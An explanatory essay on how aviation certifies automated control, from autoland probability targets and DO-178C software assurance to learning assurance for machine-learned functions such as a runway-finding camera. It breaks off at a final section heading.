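# Certification and Trust in Automated Control: What Aviation Required and What AI Systems Can Show

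## How automated control is approved, and by whom

Automatic landing, or autoland, is an autopilot function that flies an airliner down to the runway, and on many types along it, while the pilots supervise. Airlines use it mainly in fog. The airport transmits one radio beam marking the runway centreline and another marking the descent path, and two or three autopilots working in parallel follow them. A radio altimeter measures the height above the ground, and at about 50 feet the autopilot begins to raise the nose to soften the touchdown. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, lets some airlines land this way with as little as 300 feet of visibility along the runway, the lowest limit in its *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018). A landing airliner covers that distance in less than two seconds.

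Several parties have to accept autoland before that landing can happen. The manufacturer must submit its evidence, and the certifying authority must find it good enough. The airline must equip its aircraft, train its crews and ask for permission. On the night, two pilots must leave the autopilot engaged while they see only grey through the windscreen. The passengers accept it too, mostly without knowing. Regulators have let aircraft land this way since 1968, so autoland is a useful comparison for newer kinds of automated control, such as driverless cars, medical devices with software trained on data, and large language models.

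### Design, operation and reliance

In aviation, approving an automated system involves three decisions, which different people make at different times.

One form of approval is certification, a public authority's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules that apply to it. The US criteria for autoland are in the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems*, issued in May 2026 to replace guidance from 1999 and 2002. When nothing has failed, the aircraft may touch down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway in no more than one landing in a million. The same limit applies to touching down beyond 2,700 feet, and to putting the outer landing gear more than 70 feet from the centreline, which leaves five feet of pavement on a runway 150 feet wide. The manufacturer has to meet these limits across the expected range of winds, weights, approach speeds and runway slopes. Any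 malfunction that prevents a safe landing or a safe go-around (the climb away from an abandoned approach) has to be "extremely improbable", a term tied to a numerical probability. The FAA accepts a somewhat weaker standard where the system warns the pilots in time for them to step in.

Operational approval is separate permission for an operator to use a certified product in a given way. An airline that buys an aircraft certified for autoland still needs this approval to land it in fog. For visibilities under 1,000 feet, the FAA also requires qualified crews, suitable beams and lights at the airport, a maintenance programme and a written authorization. Under the FAA's approach, the least capable of the aircraft, crew and airport approach system sets the limit, so a crew qualified for 300 feet must wait for 600 if the runway is only good for 600. The authorization is a numbered paragraph, C060,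 in the document that lists what an airline may do. The FAA can rewrite that paragraph without changing any aircraft, as it did with *Removal of All Foreign Procedures and Foreign Airports* (2025). A manufacturer usually demonstrates a design once, but the airline must monitor the system's performance for as long as it uses it.

That leaves reliance, a person's decision to depend on the system at a given moment. Procedures settle much of this decision in advance. The most capable autoland systems are "fail-operational", meaning the remaining parts can still complete the landing after any single failure. The airline sets an alert height for these systems, at most 200 feet above the runway. If a redundant part fails above that height, the crew must go around, but if it fails below, the design allows the aircraft to continue to touchdown. A simpler "fail-passive" system leaves the aircraft steady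 when it fails but may stop flying the approach, so the pilots need to see enough of the runway by a set height, typically no lower than 50 feet, before they continue.

The procedure still relies on judgement. The FAA asks for an automatic system that needs no intervention from the pilot, but in the same paragraph it asks for a means of intervening when the pilot detects that the system is performing badly, so the pilot still has to monitor it.

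### Trust that people give and trust that evidence justifies

Passengers show their trust in a flight by boarding it. Few know whether a pilot or an autopilot will land the plane, and hardly any have seen a safety assessment. Their trust may well be reasonable, but only because of work that other people did, and their confidence is not further evidence that the flight is safe.

People can trust an automated system more or less than the evidence justifies. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency listed both over-trust and under-trust by human operators among the problems of AI in aviation (EASA, 2026). Both errors can occur with autoland. An aircraft taxiing near the runway can reflect the centreline beam and disturb it, so controllers keep traffic well clear in fog, but they may not on a fine day. A crew that practises an automatic landing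 in sunshine is relying on the same certified equipment with less support from the ground, and would be over-trusting it if they were as confident as they are in fog. A pilot who disconnects a healthy system at 100 feet in thick fog makes the opposite error and has to land with almost nothing to look at. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how dependable a system is in the situation at hand, which a certificate cannot establish.

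### Failure conditions and the meaning of one in a billion

How dependable a system has to be depends on the harm it could do. A failure condition is the effect of a fault on the aircraft and the people in it, which engineers grade by severity. The US rule for large aeroplanes, 14 CFR 25.1309, and its European counterpart, CS-25.1309, tie each grade to a permitted frequency. The rule uses words such as "remote", and the regulators attach numbers to the words in guidance. These are the figures in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), whose terms match the European ones:

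| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margin, possibly injuries | Remote | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
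| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

A fault with no effect on safety carries no target.

The average probability per flight hour is the number of times engineers expect the condition over the whole life of every aircraft of a type, divided by all the hours those aircraft will fly. A probability of 10⁻⁹ means one occurrence in a billion flight hours, which a single aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to accumulate. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. A catastrophic condition exactly at the limit would be expected 0.09 times in those hours, which is roughly a one-in-eleven chance of it ever occurring in the fleet. This fits the verbal definition of "extremely improbable", a condition that nobody anticipates during the operating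 life of all aeroplanes of the type. With 10,000 aircraft the expected number rises to 0.9, and a condition that meets the numerical limit may no longer fit the verbal definition. The FAA gives priority to the verbal definition, so meeting 10⁻⁹ on paper is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

The 10⁻⁹ limit comes from fairly rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. If the fleet of 1,000 had a hundred such conditions, each at the limit,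 it should expect nine catastrophes. The target protects people only because real designs have fewer conditions or keep most of them well under the limit. The FAA says the values are not accident-rate goals and justifies keeping them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. That argument depends on the operating record (counted use in service and the failures that occurred in it), and the arithmetic alone would not support it.

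The rules also forbid any single failure from leading to a catastrophe, so the calculation normally covers combinations of failures, some of which include a hidden fault. If there is a one in a thousand chance that a backup has already failed unnoticed, the part it backs up may fail no more than once in a million hours for the product of the two to reach 10⁻⁹. Multiplying them assumes that the failures are independent, which is not true of two components that share a power supply. Until recently, US rules did not stop a manufacturer from certifying an aeroplane that could be brought down by one hidden failure plus one more. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) limits both the likelihood of the hidden failure and the risk that remains once it has happened.

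The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so it relies on specialists, simulators and flight tests to judge whether pilots will notice a warning and act on it in time. Design mistakes are also hard to quantify, because a complex system has too many states for anyone to test them all. For these, regulators rely on design assurance, which the FAA calls development assurance. They look for evidence that engineers specified, built and checked the system rigorously, and they expect more rigour and more evidence the more severe the possible failure.

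### Written rules and learned behaviour

Design assurance developed around automation whose rules engineers write out. For example, engineers decided that an autopilot should begin to raise the nose below a certain height during landing, wrote that down as a requirement, and turned it into code. A reviewer can trace the code back to the requirement, and a tester can check what the autopilot does just above and just below that height.

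A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data by machine learning. Imagine a camera system that finds the runway without radio beams. Its engineers collect many thousands of pictures, mark the runway in each, and let a training program adjust the numbers inside a neural network until its answers agree with the marks. Nowhere in the result is there a line that states what a runway looks like. If the collection holds few runways under snow, the component has a weakness under snow that no engineer chose and no reviewer will find by reading the code. (Learned does not have to mean still learning. The engineers can freeze the network before it ever flies.)

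The behaviour of such a model therefore "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it", according to EASA. A regulator has to ask how the developers chose and labelled the data and whether it represents the conditions of use. These questions hardly arise for the height at which an autopilot raises the nose. The probability targets are also harder to apply. When the camera system mistakes a straight road for a runway, no part has broken, so there is no known failure rate to enter in the multiplication. Written software can also do the wrong thing while working exactly as built, but the reviewer can check it against a detailed requirement. EASA warns that, for a learned component, it may be difficult to derive a full description of the behaviour from requirements.

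### Operating domain and safety case

Any claim that a system is dependable must specify its operating domain, the set of conditions (weather, place, speed, traffic, users) in which the system is meant to work. Autoland on the Boeing 747-400, for example, is limited to 25 knots of headwind, 10 of tailwind and 25 of crosswind. The ground also matters, because the radio altimeter measures height above whatever is below the aircraft. The FAA requires manufacturers to examine a sloping runway, a runway on a hilltop and one behind a 20-foot sea wall.

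For written automation, an engineer can usually state such limits in quantities that an instrument measures. A camera system's domain would have to cover glare, haze, worn paint and wet tarmac, and it is much less clear where the limits lie or how the aircraft would detect that it had crossed them. EASA suggests that authorities' early questions include where the boundaries of the intended domain are and what the system should not be used for. An applicant who cannot answer these questions has not yet defined what the evidence is meant to show.

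A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the landing in fog, the main claim might be that this aircraft type, flown by this airline, can land safely at certain airports with 300 feet of visibility. Narrower claims support it: that the autopilot touches down within its limits, that no single failure below the alert height disables it, that crews recognise the warnings, and that the airport protects its radio beams from interference. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the author should state its assumptions where a critic can find them. US certification of large aeroplanes relies mainly on showing compliance with rules, but the manufacturer's system safety assessment serves much of the same purpose as a safety case.

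An argument of this kind can be tidy but wrong, usually because of an unexamined assumption. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that the FAA give its engineers written guidance and training so that manufacturers fully identify and justify their assumptions, data sources and methods when a design uses new technology. The FAA published such guidance alongside its 2024 rule. This advice matters more for newer technology because there is less experience to check assumptions against.

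The evidence for a safety case comes from several sources. Engineers can produce records of how they designed a function, whether they wrote its rules or fitted it to data. Mathematicians can prove that certain things never happen. A run-time safeguard, a simpler mechanism that monitors a complex function and takes over at a set limit, can catch some of the failures they could not rule out. Testers and operators count hours, miles and landings. Authorities widen a permission in stages and watch the results, and investigators reconstruct accidents. There are also crash statistics for driverless cars, clinical trials of medical devices, and psychological studies of how pilots and the public come to rely on machines. No one kind of evidence supports every claim that a safety case has to make, so each has to be assessed for what it can and cannot show.

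## Design evidence for conventional flight software

Before engineers write any code for a new flight-control system, they have to establish how much harm the system could do. To get from that judgement to approved software, they usually follow three industry standards: ARP4761A for safety assessment, ARP4754B for developing the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C for the software itself. Regulators accept these standards as one way of showing compliance, but the standards are not law and regulators will consider other methods. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the FAA's formal recognition of ARP4754 dates from 2011 and still refers to the previous revision, ARP4754A, while EASA issued guidance on the current one in December 2024.

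### From a function to its hazards

The work begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list what the aircraft has to do and ask what would happen if each function stopped or misbehaved. They start before the design is settled, so they assess functions such as pitch control (moving the nose up and down) rather than particular computers. Losing pitch control altogether would be catastrophic, and so would an uncommanded swing fully down by an elevator, the control surface on the tail. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that malfunctions and unintended actions are often more serious than a loss of function. A crew can cope with a blank altimeter more easily than with one that shows a believable altitude but is off by 500 feet.

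The same failure can receive different severity grades depending on how the system is used. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, assessed an experimental lighting controller and classed a total loss of light as harmless in the cabin lights but hazardous in the emergency lights. The FAA also expects engineers to consider conditions that make a failure worse, such as bad weather or a long diversion, and those that make it milder, such as a working backup or an alert crew. Engineers need to be careful about counting on the crew, because doing so assumes how pilots will react, and Boeing's assumption for the 737 MAX proved wrong. They must also consider failures in different systems together, since several that are each minor or major can be catastrophic in combination.

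### Fault trees and shared faults

An analyst builds a fault tree by starting from one failure condition and working backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If two things must both fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, and if either failure would be enough, the analyst adds them (a good approximation when both are small). Jama Software's *ARP4761A Introduction for Engineers and Managers* describes two rounds of this work. A preliminary assessment tests the proposed design while engineers can still change it, and a final one checks the design as built.

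Suppose two identical channels, each with its own computer, sensors and actuator, control the elevators, and the aircraft can fly with only one working. Each channel fails on average once every 100,000 hours, an average flight lasts five hours, and both channels are working at take-off.

- Chance that a given channel fails during the flight: 5 × 10⁻⁵
- Chance that both fail, if the failures are independent: (5 × 10⁻⁵)² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹
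- Average per flight hour: 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 5 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is half the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic condition. But if one channel failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both channels at once, such as a flaw in a part that both contain, shared causes add 10⁻⁸ per hour, twenty times the figure for independent failures and ten times the limit. A third identical channel would reduce the figure for independent failures to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the total would stay at about 10⁻⁸ because the shared fault disables all three. For the two-channel design to meet the limit, shared causes would have to account for no more than one channel failure in 20,000, and it is hard to see what data could establish that.

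The calculation may not be relevant, because the FAA treats failures that engineers cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and it bans catastrophic single failures. With narrow exceptions, a fault that disables both channels is therefore unacceptable, however rare engineers think it is.

Engineers use common-cause analysis to find faults and events that could disable several redundant channels at once. They look at equipment installed close together, where one leaking pipe might soak two computers, and at outside events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre. They also look for anything the channels share in design, manufacture or maintenance. Separate wiring routes and power supplies deal with many of these problems, but they don't protect against errors in identical software, because two computers running the same program on the same inputs will produce the same wrong answer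 at the same time.

### Dissimilar computers on the Airbus A320

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire, in which the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces. Airbus designed the system to tolerate design faults in those computers. Five computers share control of pitch and roll, two of one type and three of another, and different manufacturers built the two types around different processors. Each computer has one half that issues commands and another that checks them, and Airbus had separate software written for each half of each type, four programs in all. If the halves disagree, the computer drops out and another takes over. Either type can move the elevators, so a design fault confined to one type should leave the other able to control pitch. As a last resort, the pilots can steer with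 mechanical links to the rudder and the tailplane.

Engineers disagree about how much protection dissimilar software gives. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* criticises EASA for promoting it in the belief that two or more independent teams will deliver ultra-high reliability. It argues that software defects do not behave like random hardware failures, so the usual statistics are too optimistic. Two teams given the same mistaken requirement may both implement it faithfully, and they may make errors on the same difficult part of a problem. Dissimilarity is a sensible defence against a bad processor or a coding slip by one team. But even if each program fails once in 10,000 hours, multiplying those rates does not give a sound estimate of how often both will fail together.

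### Assurance levels and DO-178C

Under ARP4754B, engineers set a design assurance level (DAL) based on the severity of the failure conditions. The DAL runs from A to E and specifies how rigorous development must be. Engineers assign a level to each function, then to the hardware and software that carry it out. They must also validate the requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, before verifying that the design meets them.

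The software's level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives apply. An objective states what the developer must achieve, such as test coverage of every requirement, and mostly leaves the method open. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant should satisfy all the objectives for the assigned level and produce records that show this. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the number of objectives at levels A to D. The figures for independent checking come from Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools.

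| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Of these, with independent checking | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Statements, decisions, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but level A demands much more independence. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that independence means someone who did not produce an item must check it. The checker may work for the same company. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* counts 43 of the 71 objectives as verification.

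### Tracing requirements and controlling changes

Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown to reduce lift. In a simplified version of the logic, they should deploy when either main landing gear is on the ground and the thrust levers are at idle. Traceability means that the developer records the links from this requirement to high-level software requirements, then to low-level ones detailed enough to code from, then to particular lines of code, along with the tests at each stage. A reviewer can follow these links down to find requirements that nobody implemented, or up to find code with no corresponding requirement.

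Some requirements appear only during design. For example, a programmer might filter out electrical noise by ignoring any landing-gear signal that lasts less than a tenth of a second. The original requirement doesn't call for the delay this adds, which could matter on a short runway. Developers have to send such "derived" requirements back to the people doing the safety assessment.

Configuration control links this evidence to the correct software version. The developer records which versions of the requirements, code, tests and tools belong to each build, and every change needs approval, review and any necessary retesting. Without these controls, successful test results might apply to software that is no longer on the aircraft.

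Checking that a company has done all this takes a great deal of labour. According to Rushby's 2011 description, the FAA relies for most of it on engineers whom it approves but who work for the manufacturers and suppliers. They review a project at set stages. This creates a conflict of interest, and the usual defence is that these engineers know the product better than an outsider could. The FAA approves software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, because many hazards come from interactions between systems that work well separately. In one incident, false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched caused an aircraft to retract its leading-edge slats, which provide extra lift, during take-off.

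### Structural coverage

Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose and need to be removed. Reading the code and writing a test to match it does not count as filling the gap. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide to the previous edition, DO-178B, explains that a test that takes its expected answer from the code cannot reveal that the code omits a requirement, and may even miss simple coding errors.

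Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is the strictest measure and applies only at level A. The tests must show each condition in a decision changing the outcome by itself. The spoiler decision, "(left gear down or right gear down) and levers at idle", has three conditions and therefore eight possible combinations. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Left gear on ground | Right gear on ground | Levers at idle | Spoilers deploy |
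|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left gear and give different results. Tests 2 and 3 do the same for the right gear, and tests 1 and 4 for the levers. A weaker measure would accept two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. Those two would pass even if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or" between the landing gears. Test 1 catches that mistake, which would keep the spoilers down when the aircraft touched down on one side first.

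Tests can satisfy MC/DC and still miss a fault. Suppose the programmer had required exactly one landing gear to be on the ground. All four tests in the table would pass, because none of them has both gears on the ground, yet the spoilers would retract as soon as the aircraft settled on its wheels. Any sensible test of an ordinary landing would expose the fault. Coverage can therefore check tests written from requirements, but it cannot replace them.

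Testing every combination would close the gap, but the number of combinations doubles with each added condition. A decision with 36 conditions has about 69 billion combinations, which would take nearly 22 years to test at 100 tests a second. MC/DC needs about 37 tests for the same decision. Decisions this long are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues report that in the level A software of five airborne units, about four in five logical expressions had a single condition, and two expressions had 36 or more.

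*A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes a survey in which many developers thought the coverage objective difficult and its cost exorbitant. Rushby argues that the objective forces developers to write detailed requirements, because tests that come from the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. It also exposes unreachable code. DO-178 did not spell out these purposes, so a company proposing a substitute could satisfy one and miss the others. The measure is almost useless for learned components because a single test can give a neural network 100% coverage, as *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* notes.

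### Why software has no failure rate

A manufacturer can run a few hundred hydraulic pumps until they wear out and calculate how often they fail. Software does not wear out; a fault is present in every copy from the first day and has no effect until certain inputs trigger it. The failure rate then depends on how often those inputs occur in flight, but engineers who knew which inputs they were would fix the fault instead of calculating its rate. The rate is also hard to measure by testing, since observing a rate near one failure in a billion hours would take billions of hours.

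DO-178C rules out using its software levels as failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage saying that rates based on these levels cannot enter the safety assessment "in the same way as hardware failure rates". The standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods did not produce results that deserved confidence. The figure of 10⁻⁹ associated with level A is the target for the failure condition on the aircraft, not a measured rate for the software, although Rapita Systems' summary of the levels lists it under the heading "failure rate".

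Regulators accept design assurance in place of an estimate of how likely the software is to fail. Design assurance requires the most care where a failure would do the most harm, which is a reasonable way to allocate effort but does not provide that estimate.

### The dispute over process and failure rates

Moving from level C to level A adds nine objectives, while the permitted frequency of the associated failure condition falls by a factor of 10,000. No one has derived either figure from the other. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because the safety targets are failure rates and the objectives all concern correctness. McDermid, in *Software Safety*, asks whether there is any evidence that risk varies with the level, and considers the case for relying on evidence about the finished product instead. *Software Safety Arguments* observes that even after software enters service, it is often impossible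 to tell whether software built to a given level is as safe as intended, because failures are hard to detect in accidents and companies keep their data private.

Defenders of the process can cite the software's record with airlines. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. Software had also made flying safer. Warning systems that compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain had largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground. Such crashes had previously caused half of all aviation deaths.

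This is good evidence that the whole arrangement works, but weaker evidence for DO-178 itself. The statement predates the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Even by 2011, software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and several incidents, and the programs involved had flown far less than a billion hours. Rushby put the failure rate of recent software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. He also listed other possible reasons for the good record, including experienced companies with a strong safety culture, close supervision of suppliers, slow changes in design and thorough accident investigation. Because these factors were present alongside the standard, we cannot tell from the record how much each contributed. Rushby worried that outsourcing was already weakening some of these other factors.

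In Rushby's account, essentially all flight software failures came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. A program that pumps fuel between tanks can follow its specification exactly and still starve an engine if the specification is wrong. DO-178 seems to be very good at making code match the requirements. The process seems weaker at the handover from ARP4754, where engineers turn what the aircraft needs into what the software must do. More coverage testing would not help much there.

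There is one serious attempt to connect process with probability. It treats the evidence from development as grounds for believing that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. If *p* is the probability that this belief is correct, and *q* is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight, then Rushby and colleagues give the chance of completing *n* flights without a failure as

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

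The first term does not shrink as flights accumulate. If *p* is 0.99, there is at least a 99% chance that the software will never fail, however long the type remains in service. That is much easier to believe than a measured rate of 10⁻⁹. The second term matters most in the early months. If *q* is one in a million and the first aircraft make 10,000 flights, the chance of no failure in that period is 99.99%. A regulator can accept the aircraft for those flights, use the experience to support a larger number, and repeat the process. It never needs advance evidence for the whole life of a type, which for the A320 family had already passed 62 million flights by 2014.

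The conclusion then depends on *p*, and DO-178C does not supply a value. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that had met a particular group of objectives and estimate how many would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. They also suggested counting such failures among systems already in use. They acknowledged weaknesses in both methods. The first would measure the opinions of people who already trust the process, and the second is hindered by the same private data and undetected failures that made the original question hard to settle.

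## Design evidence for machine-learned aircraft functions

A company certifying the runway-finding camera under DO-178C could meet many of the objectives in the ordinary way. Its engineers could work out what happens if the camera gives the wrong position for the runway, assign a design assurance level, keep every version under configuration control and test the finished equipment. They would get stuck when they had to show how each requirement became a particular piece of code.

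SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of aviation's technical standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. In 2021 the committee published a "statement of concerns" as *SAE AIR6988* and EUROCAE ER-022. According to the SAE abstract, the committee compared the existing software, hardware and system standards with a typical machine-learning project, then outlined what a new standard would need.

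### Where conventional assurance breaks down

The committee's central concern was traceability. In conventional development, people design software for other people to read, and they can trace the source code to functional requirements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, contrasts this with a learned component, whose low-level design comes from a machine and has no direct link to the functions the aircraft needs.

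Engineers can still write the high-level requirements for a machine-learned function. They can refine "find the runway" into "locate the four corners of the runway to within five pixels, in daylight, from three nautical miles". They cannot write the next level, a requirement detailed enough to code from, because nobody knows how to describe a runway in terms of pixel values, which is why they need a network. The code that runs on the aircraft is short and general. It multiplies pixel values by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, typically sets negative totals to zero, and repeats this through many layers. The same code would detect tumours or traffic lights if an engineer loaded different weights. A reviewer can trace the multiplication to a requirement to run a network, but cannot trace an individual weight, such as 0.037, to any requirement.

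Structural coverage fails for the same reason. A network's code has almost no branches, so processing a single image executes nearly every line, even if the image has nothing to do with flying. Retraining the network on worse data would change its weights and cause more errors, but the coverage report would stay the same.

The weights depend on the training data, so the data partly replaces the specification. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes how a network trained to detect aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training pictures included the Robinson R66 helicopter, whose rotor sits on a pylon shaped rather like a cone. The network learned from these pictures to associate that shape with helicopters, although no engineer had written a requirement to do so.

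The labels are part of the specification too. On some runways, aircraft may not land on the first stretch of pavement, and white markings show where the landing area begins. If the people labelling the pictures mark the start of the pavement instead, the network will learn to place the start of the runway too early. In conventional software, such behaviour would go to the safety assessors as a derived requirement, but training routinely introduces it without anyone writing it down.

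This is worrying because faulty requirements caused nearly all the failures of conventional flight software that Rushby described, and machine learning depends even more on specifying the right behaviour.

Another common objection is that neural networks are unpredictable. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Luuk van Dijk, a co-founder of Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops camera systems for aircraft, told Aviation Today (2020) that this worry is "a bit of a red herring". He argued that the system itself is reproducible, and that the hard part is showing that the laboratory data represents the randomness of the real world.

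Van Dijk is right that a frozen network can give the same answer every time it receives the same picture, but he would be wrong about one that kept learning in service. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls these "learned" and "learning" AI and proposes separate methods for assuring them. Repeatability provides only limited assurance, since a deterministic camera system can still miss the same snowy runway every time.

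### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA proposes replacing the missing steps with learning assurance, which is evidence that engineers controlled the data, training and testing well enough to justify confidence in how a learned component will behave. EASA and Daedalean developed the idea in a joint report in 2020 and continued the work in a second project that ended in May 2021. Later that year, Daedalean's partner applied for approval of a product based on the company's networks. Aviation authorities routinely depend on industry for technical knowledge, but here a company helped design the process regulators would use to judge its own product.

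Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side through tests at each level. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which turns the drawing into a W.

Engineers first define the operating domain and the requirements. For the runway camera, they would state the range of light, weather, runway surfaces, distances and approach angles, and the accuracy the aircraft needs. They would also specify what should happen outside those limits, such as a warning that the position is unreliable.

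The engineers then turn the domain into data requirements. Suppose it divides into four kinds of light, five of weather, four runway surfaces, five distances and three approach angles. That makes 1,200 combinations, and 100 pictures of each would come to 120,000. Two more factors with four values each, such as the style of the runway markings and the amount of dirt on the lens, would raise the total to 19,200 combinations. Some combinations will be very hard to photograph. The engineers also need rules for labelling, checks on the labellers, and separate sets of pictures for training, tuning and the final test. Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* describes tracking every piece of data from its source through labelling.

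During training, a program adjusts the network's weights to reduce a measure of error that the engineers chose. This choice affects safety because training with a measure that treats all errors alike may produce a network that is slightly more accurate in many cases but makes a few enormous mistakes. Engineers therefore record the measure, the network's structure, the starting values and the rule for stopping, so that others can review and repeat the work.

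Model verification forms the middle peak of the W. Engineers test the trained network on pictures that were not used in training or tuning, and examine the results for each part of the operating domain as well as the average. If the network performs badly at dusk, they may collect more dusk pictures, change the network, or remove dusk from the domain. Removing dusk is legitimate provided the aircraft can detect it.

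The process moves down again at implementation. Engineers train networks on large computers and often have to compress them to fit the smaller computers on aircraft. They may round the weights, so that 0.037 becomes 0.04, or remove connections that seem to contribute little. Each change is tiny, but a network may contain millions of weights, and the compressed version is strictly a different network from the one that passed the tests.

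The engineers must therefore verify that the compressed network still meets its accuracy requirements and produces answers in time on the target hardware, with the real processor and cameras. Daedalean uses a laboratory bench that reproduces the aircraft's connections and electrical power, and runs hundreds of scenarios on it with real and simulated video. Finally, engineers check that the evidence covers both the data and the original requirements.

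The FAA has tried this process with Daedalean on a landing guidance system, to see whether it could satisfy the intent of American certification. AVweb reports that, from almost five kilometres away, the system detected a runway that was not in its training set. This is good evidence that it had not simply memorised particular runways, but one runway is not enough to estimate how often the system would miss others.

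### Measuring generalisation, robustness and representativeness

The W-shaped process tells engineers when to collect evidence, but they also need ways of measuring three properties.

Generalisation is a network's ability to perform as well on new inputs from its operating domain as on those used in training. Engineers estimate it from the final test set. If the set contains *m* independent pictures drawn from the same conditions as service, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the test can be:

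chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε ≤ exp(−2*m*ε²)

The engineers need about 15,000 pictures to be 95% confident that the true rate is at most one percentage point worse than the measured one. They need about 1.5 million to narrow that margin to a tenth of a point. Sharper formulas require fewer pictures when the network makes few mistakes, but the number still grows quickly as the target becomes stricter.

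A camera taking 30 pictures a second would collect 1.5 million in 14 hours, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the video provides far fewer than 1.5 million independent tests. The inequality also stops applying if engineers keep adjusting the network until it passes the same final test, because they are then fitting it to the test pictures.

Data representativeness is the degree to which a data set has the same mix of conditions as the operating domain. Completeness means that the data covers the whole domain, including rare conditions. A representative data set can still reveal little about a rare danger. Suppose one landing in a hundred takes place on a snowy runway, and the network fails on 10% of snowy pictures and 0.1% of the others. A representative test of 10,000 pictures would show about 20 failures, an overall error rate of 0.2%, although the rate in snow is fifty times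 higher. Engineers therefore need a representative set to estimate the average error rate and a second set, with a deliberately high share of snowy pictures, to examine performance in snow.

Robustness is a network's ability to keep its answers within acceptable limits when its input is disturbed or abnormal. Raindrops, a dead pixel or a slight change in brightness should not shift the reported position of the runway sideways. Engineers can test for this by adding disturbances to their pictures, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. If each pixel in a black-and-white picture of one million pixels can stay the same or become one step lighter or darker, the number of possible versions has more than 477,000 digits. Mathematicians can sometimes prove a result for all these versions at once, at least for small networks.

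EASA acknowledged that engineers lacked agreed methods. In its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA said it would use research, particularly the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project, to complete the anticipated means of compliance. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* notice on the final report, Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis spent two years on the project. They studied methods and tools for assessing generalisation, data completeness and representativeness, and robustness, and aimed to find concrete ways for applicants to comply.

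MLEAP addressed the right problem but did not settle what regulators should accept. More than two years after the concept paper, EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities still listed data selection, labelling and representativeness among the questions for a regulator to ask each applicant. A method that measures how well a data set matches a list of conditions cannot easily reveal a condition missing from the list, such as the traffic cone, which few people would have thought to include before it turned up.

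### The rules in late 2026

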